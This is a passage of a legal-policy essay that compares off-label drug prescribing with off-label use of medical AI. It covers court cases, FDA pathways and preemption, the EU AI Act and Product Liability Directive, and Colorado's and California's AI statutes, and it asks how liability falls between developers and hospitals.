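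China's Physician Law of 2021 allows doctors to prescribe off-label only if there is no better treatment, good evidence supports the use, the patient consents and the hospital has reviewed it. In *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)*, Liang and Cai (2025) found 46 relevant court judgments from 2014 to 2024, of which 41 held the hospital liable. The most common stated reason was a lack of evidence for the treatment, followed by failure to obtain informed consent. Only five of the disputes arose after the law. People also rarely sue over a treatment that worked, so the proportion is a poor guide to the risk of an average prescription.

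One obstetrics department's records suggest that such conditions can improve practice. Between 2021 and 2022, the share of its inpatient off-label prescriptions that lacked sufficient evidence fell from 30% to 9%. There was no comparison hospital, so the law may not have been the only cause.

### Treatments that doctors found and treatments that spread too far

The freedom to prescribe off-label has led to treatments that companies had no plans to develop. In 2008, doctors in Bordeaux reported that propranolol, an old heart drug, had shrunk a disfiguring growth of blood vessels on the face of a baby they were treating for a heart problem. Other doctors tried it, and a company then tested it in 460 infants. The growths completely or nearly disappeared in 60% of those on the most effective regimen, compared with 4% on a placebo. The FDA approved a version for infants in 2014.

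Bevacizumab, a cancer drug, shows how off-label use can help patients even when the manufacturer has reason not to pursue that use. Eye doctors found that small injections of it slowed a common cause of blindness in old age. Its maker, Genentech, also sold an approved drug for the same condition at about $2,000 a dose, while a dose of bevacizumab cost about $50. In a publicly funded trial of 1,208 patients, reported in 2011, the two drugs preserved sight equally well when given monthly. But Rusz and colleagues mention a Romanian patient who went blind after a bevacizumab injection and whose doctor was accused of malpractice.

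The same freedom allowed the diet treatment fen-phen to spread in the 1990s. The FDA had approved fenfluramine and phentermine separately for short-term use, but doctors prescribed them together to millions of Americans, often for many months. No large trial had tested the combination's long-term safety. In 1997 doctors reported unusual heart valve disease in 24 women who had taken it, and the manufacturers withdrew fenfluramine within months. The company that sold fenfluramine eventually set aside about $21 billion for claims, seven times what GlaxoSmithKline paid in 2012. Liability for injuries can therefore cost a manufacturer far more than a fine for promotion, but in this case it came only after patients had been harmed.

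## What carries over from off-label drugs to AI

When a hospital uses an adult sepsis tool on a six-year-old, it is much like a doctor prescribing her an adult drug. American law gives doctors similar freedom in both cases and sets similar limits on promotion. The Stratus product in the Acclarent prosecution, for example, was a device rather than a drug. But the off-label rules assume that a company has shown its product works for at least one purpose and has stated that purpose in writing. For many AI systems used in medicine, the company has not done one or both of these things.

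### Labels that leave out the patients

Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, counts 1,247 FDA-authorised AI-enabled devices. Yearly authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024. A hospital can tell whether it is using one of these devices off-label only if the statement of intended use addresses the relevant point, such as the patient's age.

Many statements don't. In *How AI should be used in radiology* (2024), van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues looked for six elements drawn from international standards in the statements for 139 radiology AI products on sale in the European Union in 2022.

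| Element | Products whose statement included it |
|---|---|
| How the product works | 116 (83%) |
| Part of the body | 115 (83%) |
| Medical condition | 89 (64%) |
| Intended user | 81 (58%) |
| Patients | 29 (21%) |
| Setting | 24 (17%) |

Only seven products had all six, and 78 had three or fewer.

Suppose an intended-use statement describes a tool that finds fractures on X-rays and doesn't mention age. A hospital that uses it on children can argue that it stayed within the intended use. The developer can reply that it tested the tool only on adults. The hospital should usually win this argument, because the developer wrote the statement and could have limited it to adults. But the vagueness does harm even before a dispute, because a hospital that doesn't realise it is going beyond the evidence has no reason to run its own test.

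Of the 56 statements with disclaimers, 13 had one that conflicted with what the developer claimed for the product. One tool listed suspected findings on chest X-rays and marked their location, but was "not intended to be used as a diagnostic device". Read literally, that disclaimer would make almost any practical use a misuse, so a court is unlikely to give it much weight.

The audit is four years old and relied on what companies chose to send. Some may have sent shortened statements, and the companies behind another 46 products did not respond. However, the researchers gave credit even for elements that a statement mentioned only vaguely.

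*Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Davis, 2024) cites a study of 119 devices, 15 of which were advertised with AI features that their FDA clearance did not mention. *Should we label AI systems like prescription drugs* (MIT News, 2024) describes one remedy, a standard label for health AI that would list approved uses, "ingredients" and possible side effects, as a drug's label does.

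### A device that needs testing like a drug

Even a complete label covers only the uses the developer had in mind. Doctors can often judge whether another use of an ordinary device is safe by thinking about how it works. Kim's example is a catheter, a thin tube that doctors insert into a vein. To judge whether it suits a vein other than the one on the label, they can compare its width and flow rate with that vein.

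Knowing how a drug is made isn't enough to predict its effects. Doctors learned by observing patients that Adderall, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, also suppresses appetite. Similarly, knowing how engineers built an AI model reveals little about its accuracy on children. Kim cites an experiment in which researchers retrained the same language model several times, changing only the random starting values in its last layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points.

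The law nevertheless treats AI models like other medical devices, such as catheters. About 96% of authorised AI devices reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, under which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which need not use AI. Kim traces one AI tool for measuring breast density through a chain of such comparisons to 1991, and many products in the chain had no AI. A 2024 study that Kim cites found disclosed clinical trials for only 3% of authorised AI devices.

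Under this pathway, the FDA can ask for performance data when a product works differently from its predecessor, and it often does for imaging software, so Kim overstates the case in describing the pathway as free of testing requirements. The more serious weakness for off-label use is that data on adults with one condition are of little use in predicting how the product will perform for anyone else.

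Kim also believes that off-label drugs have caused less harm than one might expect, partly because trials establish safe doses. But in the Quebec study, off-label prescriptions without strong evidence led to more adverse events, even though every drug had passed trials for some use.

Off-label use of AI can also begin without anyone choosing it. Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke analyses brain scans and alerts a doctor to those that may show a stroke, so that the doctor reads them sooner. The FDA cleared it for prioritising scans, not for diagnosis. But the model must have learned to recognise signs of stroke to do this, and a doctor who finds that its alerts are usually right may gradually start to assume that a scan without an alert shows no stroke. In April 2022 the FDA wrote to healthcare providers because some were not using stroke triage software as intended. Unlike off-label prescribing,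 which produces a prescription, a habit of trusting software leaves no such record.

### Proposals for reform

Davis would require developers of AI devices to assess foreseeable off-label uses before the FDA authorises a product, and to describe the risks in a manual that both hospitals and doctors receive. Davis's reasons are that off-label use is normal in medicine, few doctors have training in AI, and the developer knows most about the product. Davis also wants AI courses for doctors and binding rules on monitoring after sale, because FDA guidance does not bind companies.

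The proposal draws on *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a Washington Supreme Court case about a surgical robot. The manual warned against using the robot for prostate operations on obese patients. A surgeon used it on one anyway, and the patient suffered serious complications. The court held that the manufacturer had to warn the hospital that bought the robot as well as the surgeon, since hospitals decide who may use such machines. The same reasoning fits the sepsis case, where a committee switched the tool on and no doctor chose it for the child. Under *Taylor*, a developer that had warned only the doctors would not have met its duty to warn.

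Requiring developers to list foreseeable uses would help if the lists included test results. Without them, a cautious developer could list every use it had not studied, and hospitals would learn no more than they do from the warning "outputs may be inaccurate." Training physicians is also a weak safeguard on its own, since planted errors misled even those who had taken an AI course.

Kim proposes larger changes. An AI device would have to perform at least as well as its predecessor on recent data that its developer had not used for training. The FDA could also refuse to clear a product because of dangerous uses that its developer had not proposed. At present, if people are likely to use a 510(k) device in a harmful way that its label does not cover, the FDA can require a statement about that use on the label. Refusing to clear a sepsis tool designed for adults would protect children from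 it but would also deny it to adults. An age check would protect children while keeping the tool available to adults.

Kim's more radical options are to regulate medical AI as a drug or to create a new FDA centre for it. Kim concedes that the FDA's existing drug centre lacks software expertise and that constant updates would fit drug procedures badly.

Ethicists have tended to look for a compromise. Whitney and colleagues, writing about medical imaging, compare three models of ethical responsibility and prefer one in which developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients share responsibility for preventing future harm, because they think a complete ban on off-label use would deprive patients of real benefits. Sharing responsibility is a sensible way to plan a project, but a court would still have to decide who should pay when the plan fails. If four parties share a duty to test a tool on children,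 each can also assume that another has done it.

There is little evidence of what clinicians think. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, Smith and Ives (2025) surveyed 42 people in a British pilot study, including 13 health professionals and 19 patients. Asked about a rule that professionals should use AI only for its designed purpose, 36 called it essential or important, but the comments were more divided. Some feared that the rule would stifle innovation, one pointed out that doctors already prescribe diabetes drugs for weight loss, and another suggested allowing off-label use with ethical approval. The sample was small and self-selected, and the published figures do not separate professionals from patients, so the survey cannot establish what the profession accepts.

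### Six differences between a drug and an AI system

The case for leaving off-label decisions to doctors rests on features of drugs that AI systems may lack.

| | Prescription drug | AI system | Who should bear more responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability after sale | The same tablet for decades | The developer can replace the model, and local data can shift | Developer for updates, deployer for local changes |
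| Gatekeeper | A prescriber, usually with a pharmacist | A hospital committee, or nobody | Deployer in hospitals, developer for consumer products |
| Evidence from use | Builds up across patients and countries | May not apply to a new version or another site | Deployer for collecting it, developer for combining it |
| Power to see and block a use | The manufacturer cannot stop a prescription | The developer often can | Developer |
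| People one decision reaches | Usually one patient | A whole ward or more | Deployer |
| Label | Always, after detailed review | Often vague, and absent for general-purpose models | Developer |

Much off-label prescribing relies on experience, which stays relevant because the drug stays the same. A paediatrician who has given children the same drug for ten years has ten years of relevant observations, whereas a hospital that has used a sepsis tool for ten years may have two years' experience with each of five versions. The developer should be liable for changes caused by its updates, and the hospital for changes in its own patients and equipment.

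A prescriber and a pharmacist can each question an unusual dose. Software that a hospital runs on every record gets that kind of scrutiny only once, when the committee approves it, so the committee's review should be better than the individual checks it replaces. Consumers have no professional checking how they use AI, so only the developer can provide that safeguard.

Experience with drugs also accumulates more easily than experience with AI models, because doctors publish reports that their colleagues elsewhere can use. A hospital's finding that a model works on its child patients may not hold at another hospital. Each deployer therefore has to collect some evidence itself. Only the developer deals with all the deployers, so it can notice when several hospitals report the same failure.

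The clearest reason to put more responsibility on an AI developer than on a drug company is that the developer may be able to block a use. A drug company cannot stop a pharmacy from filling a child's prescription, and off-label law reflects that. The developer of the sepsis system could have blocked children's records, but a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is closer to a drug company.

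The number of people affected is a reason to expect more of a hospital using an AI tool than of a doctor prescribing off-label. A doctor usually decides for one patient and can stop if the treatment goes badly. A hospital that switches on a tool decides for everyone in the unit, and the tool may repeat the same mistake for months. Having more patients also makes testing affordable. If a children's unit admits 3,000 patients a year and a local test costs $60,000, the test costs $20 per child in the first year. A doctor treating one patient can reasonably say that a trial was impossible, but the hospital would struggle to make that claim.

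### Language models with no medical label

The American Medical Association found that 66% of physicians regularly use AI tools, according to *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology* (2026). Some of these tools only help with paperwork, but others are general-purpose language models that doctors ask about diagnoses and treatments. The FDA has not authorised those models for any medical purpose, so they have no label to depart from, and calling this use "off-label" is misleading. A doctor who prescribes an adult drug to a child, by contrast, knows that the drug has passed trials in adults.

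Developers who want to write a label can have trouble doing so. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) explains why with a hypothetical lung cancer tool built on a language model. Its developer intends it to help general practitioners decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms. One doctor uploads an X-ray and asks whether it shows signs of cancer, which is the intended use. Another doctor asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess. The different wording turns a cancer tool into one for lung disease in general, without any change to the software.

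European device law, like the FDA's system, expects a developer to define the intended use first, then estimate the risks, reduce them and monitor what remains. If users can create new uses by typing, the first step is unreliable, and so are the steps that depend on it. Onitiu and colleagues propose that developers instead start by working out who will use the model, what those people will ask it and what new hazards could arise, and then derive the intended use from the answers.

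This is good advice, but the developer is partly responsible for the difficulty. It could replace the text box with a button that runs a single assessment for cancer, and the label would then describe nearly everything the product can do. If it keeps the text box because customers like the flexibility, it should expect them to use the product in ways the label doesn't cover. The law on foreseeable misuse would probably lead to the same conclusion.

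In the United States, some medical software needs no FDA authorisation at all. A 2016 statute excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It gives its recommendations to health professionals.
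- It lets them independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA relaxed its reading of this exemption in January 2026. In earlier guidance, it had treated a single recommendation as a sign that the software was a device. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. The FDA has treated urgent alarms, such as those for sepsis, as devices because a clinician with minutes to act has no time to review the reasoning.

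A chatbot that advises patients directly fails the third condition. It may still be unregulated if its developer does not intend it for medical use, though inviting people to upload their health records would be evidence of that intent. The fourth condition is the hardest for a language model to meet. A doctor can check a guideline the model links to, but the model's account of its reasoning may be wrong even when it is fluent.

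Software exempt from the FDA's rules is still subject to negligence law, and relying on the exemption could hurt a developer in court. To claim it, the developer must say that clinicians can check the basis of each recommendation, and an injured patient can then challenge whether they could. A doctor who relied on exempt software also has less of an excuse than one who relied on an authorised device, because no regulator had reviewed the software for any medical use. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) notes wide agreement that the people who produce and sign an imaging report are responsible for it, whatever software they used.

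### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

Under a doctrine called preemption, FDA authorisation can sometimes protect a developer from state-law claims, which include almost all negligence and product liability claims. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, and the Supreme Court has held that a state's liability rules can count as such requirements.

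The leading case, *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), involved an off-label use. Charles Riegel's doctor put a balloon catheter into a badly calcified artery, which the label advised against, and inflated it beyond the label's maximum pressure. The balloon burst. The FDA had authorised the catheter through premarket approval, its strictest process, in which it spends an average of 1,200 hours reviewing the evidence on a device's safety and effectiveness. After approval, the manufacturer needed the agency's permission to make any change to the design or label that affected safety. The Supreme Court ruled that a state jury could not decide that the approved design or label should have been different.

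The 510(k) pathway usually gives no such protection. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a woman sue over a failed pacemaker that had reached the market that way. The FDA had reviewed whether the pacemaker was equivalent to an older one but had not required any particular design. Such reviews took about 20 hours on average.

Most AI developers are therefore exposed to state claims. By Kim's count, 1,195 of the 1,247 authorised AI devices came through 510(k), and only 16 are in the highest risk class, which normally requires premarket approval. Developers may not even be able to cite clearance at trial, because some federal courts have kept juries from hearing about it on the ground that it is weak evidence of safety.

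There is an exception when the FDA has imposed a specific requirement on a type of device. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court blocked a claim about the warnings on tampons because an FDA regulation specified what those warnings had to cover. The maker of the Sepsis ImmunoScore could try a similar argument, since the FDA wrote special controls for that type of device. Few other AI developers could make that argument. The five largest categories of AI devices, which contain nearly half of all AI devices, have no special controls that relate to AI.

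Courts have disagreed about whether premarket approval still protects a manufacturer from lawsuits when it promotes off-label uses. Patients have sued Medtronic for allegedly promoting such uses of Infuse, a bone-graft product with premarket approval. In *Ramirez v. Medtronic* (2013), a trial court in Arizona allowed claims of this kind, reasoning that a company that promotes a use the FDA never reviewed should not benefit from the review. A federal appeals court blocked a similar claim in *Caplinger v. Medtronic* (2015).

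Preemption also affects the choice between reforms. If Congress required premarket approval for most medical AI, patients would get better-tested products but could lose most of their claims against developers. The statute protects manufacturers but not hospitals, so more of the loss would fall on hospitals, doctors and patients. Patients could keep more of these claims if AI were regulated as a drug, because the Supreme Court held in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that FDA approval of a brand-name drug's label does not generally prevent a patient from suing over inadequate warnings.

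### What to keep and what to replace

Doctors should remain free to depart from an AI device's label for a particular patient. An adult-sized 17-year-old with signs of infection may well benefit from an adult sepsis score, provided the doctor knows the score is meant for adults, has a reason to use it anyway and keeps watching the patient. The rule that a company's conduct can reveal a product's intended use also carries over easily. If a developer labels a tool for adults only but its sales staff demonstrate it on children's records, the developer is behaving much as Acclarent did.

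The freedom applies less well to a hospital that switches on a tool for a whole new group of patients, because no doctor has weighed the decision for each of them and the hospital can test the tool first. Local validation is the natural substitute. The hospital could run the tool silently in the children's unit, recording its alerts without showing them to staff, and check them against which children developed sepsis. In a unit with 40 sepsis cases a year, a tool that caught 24 would have a measured sensitivity of 60%, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. Even that wide range is enough to show that the tool falls short of the 85% it might achieve in adults. Smaller units would have to pool their results.

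Someone also has to know how often off-label use happens. For drugs, researchers often have to infer this. *Automated Detection of Off-Label Drug Use* (Jung, LePendu and colleagues, 2014) describes a model trained to find likely off-label uses in doctors' free-text notes. AI software could count the patients who fall outside its stated limits, and developers could report those counts, along with any known failures, to their customers and the FDA. The FDA warns against using its current database of device incidents to calculate how often devices fail, partly because the reports are incomplete. The counts would not fill in the missing reports, but they would show how many patients were exposed to off-label use.

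American law rewards drug companies for studying their drugs in children by giving them six extra months without generic competition. That reward is harder to copy for AI because it is worth little to a software company that has no generic competitors waiting. But testing software can cost much less than testing a drug because, as Kim points out, developers can test many models on the same patient records without recruiting new patients each time. A final study would still have to follow clinicians using the tool, but the sepsis developer could have tried its software on a children's hospital's past records before any hospital relied on it for a child.

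## Statutes that assign duties to developers and deployers

Legislators in Europe and a few American states now set some of the duties of AI developers and deployers in advance, in two kinds of statute. Nobody had told the sepsis developer beforehand that it had to test its software on children's records, and a court would decide after the injury whether a careful company would have done so.

Regulatory statutes set rules of conduct, and a public authority fines companies that break them. The fines go to the state, so victims receive none of the money. Compensation statutes let victims recover their losses from a company, whether or not a regulator has acted. The European Union has a major law of each kind, the AI Act for regulation and the new Product Liability Directive for compensation. A company can avoid a fine under the AI Act and still owe damages under the Directive.

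### What the AI Act requires of developers

Most of the duties in the AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, and software like the sepsis tool probably falls in this group. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

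None of the high-risk duties apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The Commission, the EU's executive, had wanted the start to depend on when technical standards were ready, but lawmakers preferred fixed dates, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

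Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use the developer specifies, including its context and conditions. The definition covers sales materials and statements as well as instructions, so a developer cannot limit the intended purpose in the manual while advertising broader uses. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. This is similar to the concept in American common law, but here it gives the developer duties before anyone is hurt.

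Under Article 9, the developer must estimate the risks of both the intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must then remove or reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Like the American Restatement, Article 9 puts design before warnings.

However, the text does not make clear whether developers must reduce the risks of misuse or only assess them. The duty to adopt protective measures refers back to the risks of intended use, and the clause on misuse mentions only estimating and evaluating risks. A developer could therefore argue that it must study the danger to children but need not build an age check. Article 14 weakens that argument because it requires human oversight designed to reduce risks from foreseeable misuse as well. No court has had to decide between these readings.

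Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the input data it needs and any foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A notice that "outputs may be inaccurate" would fall well short of this. The sepsis developer could surely foresee children's records reaching the tool, so it would have to warn about them.

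### What it requires of deployers

Under Article 26, a deployer must take measures to ensure that it follows the system's instructions for use. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A hospital that fed children's records into a tool intended for adults would probably break the rules on both instructions and data.

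The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that even correct use presents a serious enough risk, it must tell the developer and the regulator and suspend use. The monitoring duty helps with gradual distribution shift, because a hospital that never looked at its results for three years would have been in breach throughout. But the deployer monitors according to the developer's instructions, and if those require only checks on input data, it could follow them fully and still miss pure concept shift.

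For breaches of these duties, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. Victims can complain to a regulator, and people affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation, but neither right entitles them to compensation.

### When a deployer becomes the developer

Article 25 of the AI Act moves the developer's duties to another company if that company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk (official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*).

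Suppose a recruitment firm takes a general-purpose chatbot that is not high-risk, writes instructions for scoring CVs and sells the result to employers under the name HireRank. Screening applicants is one of the listed high-risk purposes, so the firm has made the system high-risk by changing its purpose. The firm becomes the provider of HireRank, even if it never altered the underlying model.

From December 2027, the firm would have to run the risk assessment, write the instructions, prepare technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act's requirements) and register the system. An employer that buys HireRank and uses it as instructed is a deployer. If the firm also uses HireRank to hire its own staff, it has both sets of duties.

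The chatbot's developer is no longer the provider of that system, but it has to help the firm. The 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. If the developer knows that its model scores people lower for gaps in their employment history, it has to tell the firm.

Under a large exception, the developer owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The recruitment firm would then have all the duties of a provider but no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to perform them. It would still receive the general documentation that the Act requires from makers of general-purpose models. This seems fair to a firm that ignored a clear prohibition, but it also lets developers avoid the duty to help by writing one sentence.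 A regulator should be slow to accept that sentence from a developer whose sales staff pursue recruitment firms.

The law is less clear when someone uses an existing system for a high-risk purpose without building anything. For example, a shop manager might paste 40 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the best five. It is debatable whether this "modifies" a purpose that only the developer can specify. If it does, thousands of small employers could become providers without realizing it. CERRE reported in June 2026 that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain.

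*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, discusses a threshold of one third of the original training computation, above which anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. A recruitment firm's fine-tuning would use far less, so the firm can be the provider of HireRank while the chatbot company remains the provider of the model inside it.

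The hospital in the sepsis case would probably stay a deployer. Its tool was already high-risk, so the rule on new purposes does not apply, and using unchanged software in another ward is hard to describe as modifying it. The hospital would have breached its own duties under Article 26 without acquiring the developer's. If it had retrained the tool on children's records without the developer's involvement, it would probably have acquired those duties as well.

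### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. A correction published in May 2026 clarified that it covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

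The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover a lost job or a refused loan. An applicant whom HireRank wrongly rejects would have to rely on other law, such as national rules on discrimination.

The child's kidney damage qualifies. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The court must also consider the labelling, which helps the developer of the sepsis tool. It must consider, too, whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so, which helps the family. Neither point is decisive, since even a good sepsis tool misses some cases.

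#### Updates and control

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The new directive keeps this defence except for defects caused by software, updates or a lack of updates needed for safety, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. The ability to supply updates counts as control, so most companies that license or host AI systems will have that control.

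This could make developers liable for some failures caused by distribution shift. Suppose the adult ward's patients grow older over three years and the tool starts missing many more cases. The developer would say that only the hospital had changed, and the family would reply that the tool needed retraining, which the developer could have supplied. Liability under the directive does not require carelessness, and its defence for undiscoverable defects depends on the objective state of scientific knowledge rather than what the developer knew. That defence looks weak here because comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal such a decline. It is stronger where the hospital declined an update or where no feasible update would have helped. European courts have not yet decided how far developers' liability for such failures extends.

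Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. The new manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it did not modify.

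A modification that the original manufacturer authorises stays within that manufacturer's control. If a European hospital trained a tool on its own records with the developer's consent, as Epic's customers do with its second sepsis model, the developer would remain responsible as the manufacturer. A hospital that retrained the tool without permission could itself be treated as the manufacturer.

#### Evidence and presumptions

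Victims of software failures often lack access to the evidence. Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. American litigants already have broad rights to such disclosure, but these rights are unusual in much of Europe.

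The directive also eases the burden of proof. A court presumes that a product is defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it had to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. A further presumption applies when the claimant faces excessive technical or scientific difficulty, but the claimant must still show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. In the sepsis case, the developer could try to prove that the nurse would have called the doctor just as late without the tool.

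The presumption about safety rules connects the two European laws. A developer that never assessed foreseeable misuse would risk a fine under the AI Act and make it easier for a victim to prove a defect. Because of the postponement, victims cannot use the presumption for breaches of the Act's high-risk duties until the end of 2027 at the earliest, a year after the directive starts to apply. Victims injured in between must rely on other safety rules or prove the defect another way.

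Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group, the European Justice Forum, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. Business leaders and lawyers at the forum's March 2026 meeting warned that countries might apply the directive inconsistently and so increase the risk of litigation. Their concern is reasonable for phrases such as "excessive difficulties", which a judge in one country may find in almost any AI case and a judge in another only rarely.

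#### Contracts and careless hospitals

A company cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a developer's statement excluding a use can relieve the developer of duties towards a company that adapts its system, but the same statement cannot remove a victim's claim. At most, it is evidence about the product's labelling.

A hospital's carelessness does not reduce what the developer owes an injured child. The developer can only try to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards, under national law. Businesses can agree among themselves who finally pays, and a small software company can have a customer waive the right to reclaim damages from it.

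#### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Hungary adopted its legislation early, on December 16, 2025, according to Faegre Drinker. Some countries will probably be late, since only about a third had published draft laws as of June 2026, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A victim in a late country cannot sue a private company on the directive alone. National judges would have to interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the victim might have a claim against the state for the delay.

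### Claims against deployers in Europe

The directive gives victims no claim against a hospital or employer that merely uses an AI system, because it is not a manufacturer. In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law for such cases, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims against both developers and deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault caused what the system did or failed to do.

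The Commission withdrew the proposal on February 11, 2025, according to Lexis+'s *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the EU Product Liability Directive)*. Claims against deployers therefore depend on the negligence laws of the 27 EU countries. In the sepsis case, the family would find the developer easier to sue, even though the hospital decided to go beyond the stated limits.

How much the proposal's withdrawal matters depends on the country and the type of case. German law already presumes that whoever treats a patient made an error if harm results from a risk they could fully control. The withdrawal matters more to a rejected job applicant, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover that kind of loss. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gap and argues for new legislation in an October 2026 interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for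 Advanced AI?*. Any new directive would take years to reach national courts.

### Colorado's rewritten law

Colorado passed the first comprehensive American AI statute in 2024 and repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. The statute would have imposed a duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and required risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that none of these requirements remain.

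The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. Developers must describe to deployers the technology's intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and provide instructions for monitoring and human review. They must also report material updates. Deployers must tell people that they use such technology, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

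Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so a person who never received a notice cannot sue over it under the new law. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Most of the duties do not apply to health-care providers or to medical devices under FDA oversight, so they would have little effect on the sepsis case.

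The statute does affect compensation in one type of private lawsuit, a claim of unlawful discrimination under existing state law. In such a claim, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer. The developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.

Suppose a developer sells a tool for ranking warehouse applicants, and an employer uses it to choose managers, but the tool ranks older candidates lower. Under the ordinary law of foreseeable misuse, the developer might be liable because it could easily have expected this use. In a Colorado discrimination suit, the developer would not be liable unless it had done something like demonstrate the tool for choosing managers. The statute does not change product liability law, so this protection would not apply to a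 claim for physical injury.

Colorado also treats adaptation differently from Europe. A firm that turns a chatbot into HireRank and sells it becomes a developer, as it would under the AI Act. But a company that builds such a tool only for its own hiring has only a deployer's duties, because the definition of a developer excludes internal use. The definition also excludes a supplier that has no actual knowledge that its component ended up in a covered system. This protects the maker of an ordinary software library, but it gives a larger supplier a reason not to ask what its customers are building.

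Enforcement may not begin on time. xAI sued over the 2024 act, and a federal court barred enforcement of that act or its replacement at the joint request of xAI and the attorney general. The order covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still suspended in early October. The detailed rules were still in draft at the end of that month. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise is not binding and asks for a grace period of at least twelve months.

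### California's rule on autonomous AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Sebastian Heyneman sued in California over the Davos sponsorship, the agent's developer could not use that defense.

Under AB 316, the company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deal, that its product did not cause the loss or that someone else was at fault. The law prevents both developers and deployers from blaming the software, which no one can sue, but it favours neither group. Ordinary rules still determine which of them is liable.

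California's separate privacy regulations on automated decisions also start on January 1, 2027. They cover fewer systems than Colorado's law because they apply only to technology that substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An employer whose managers properly review each score could be covered in Colorado but not in California.

### Federal proposals

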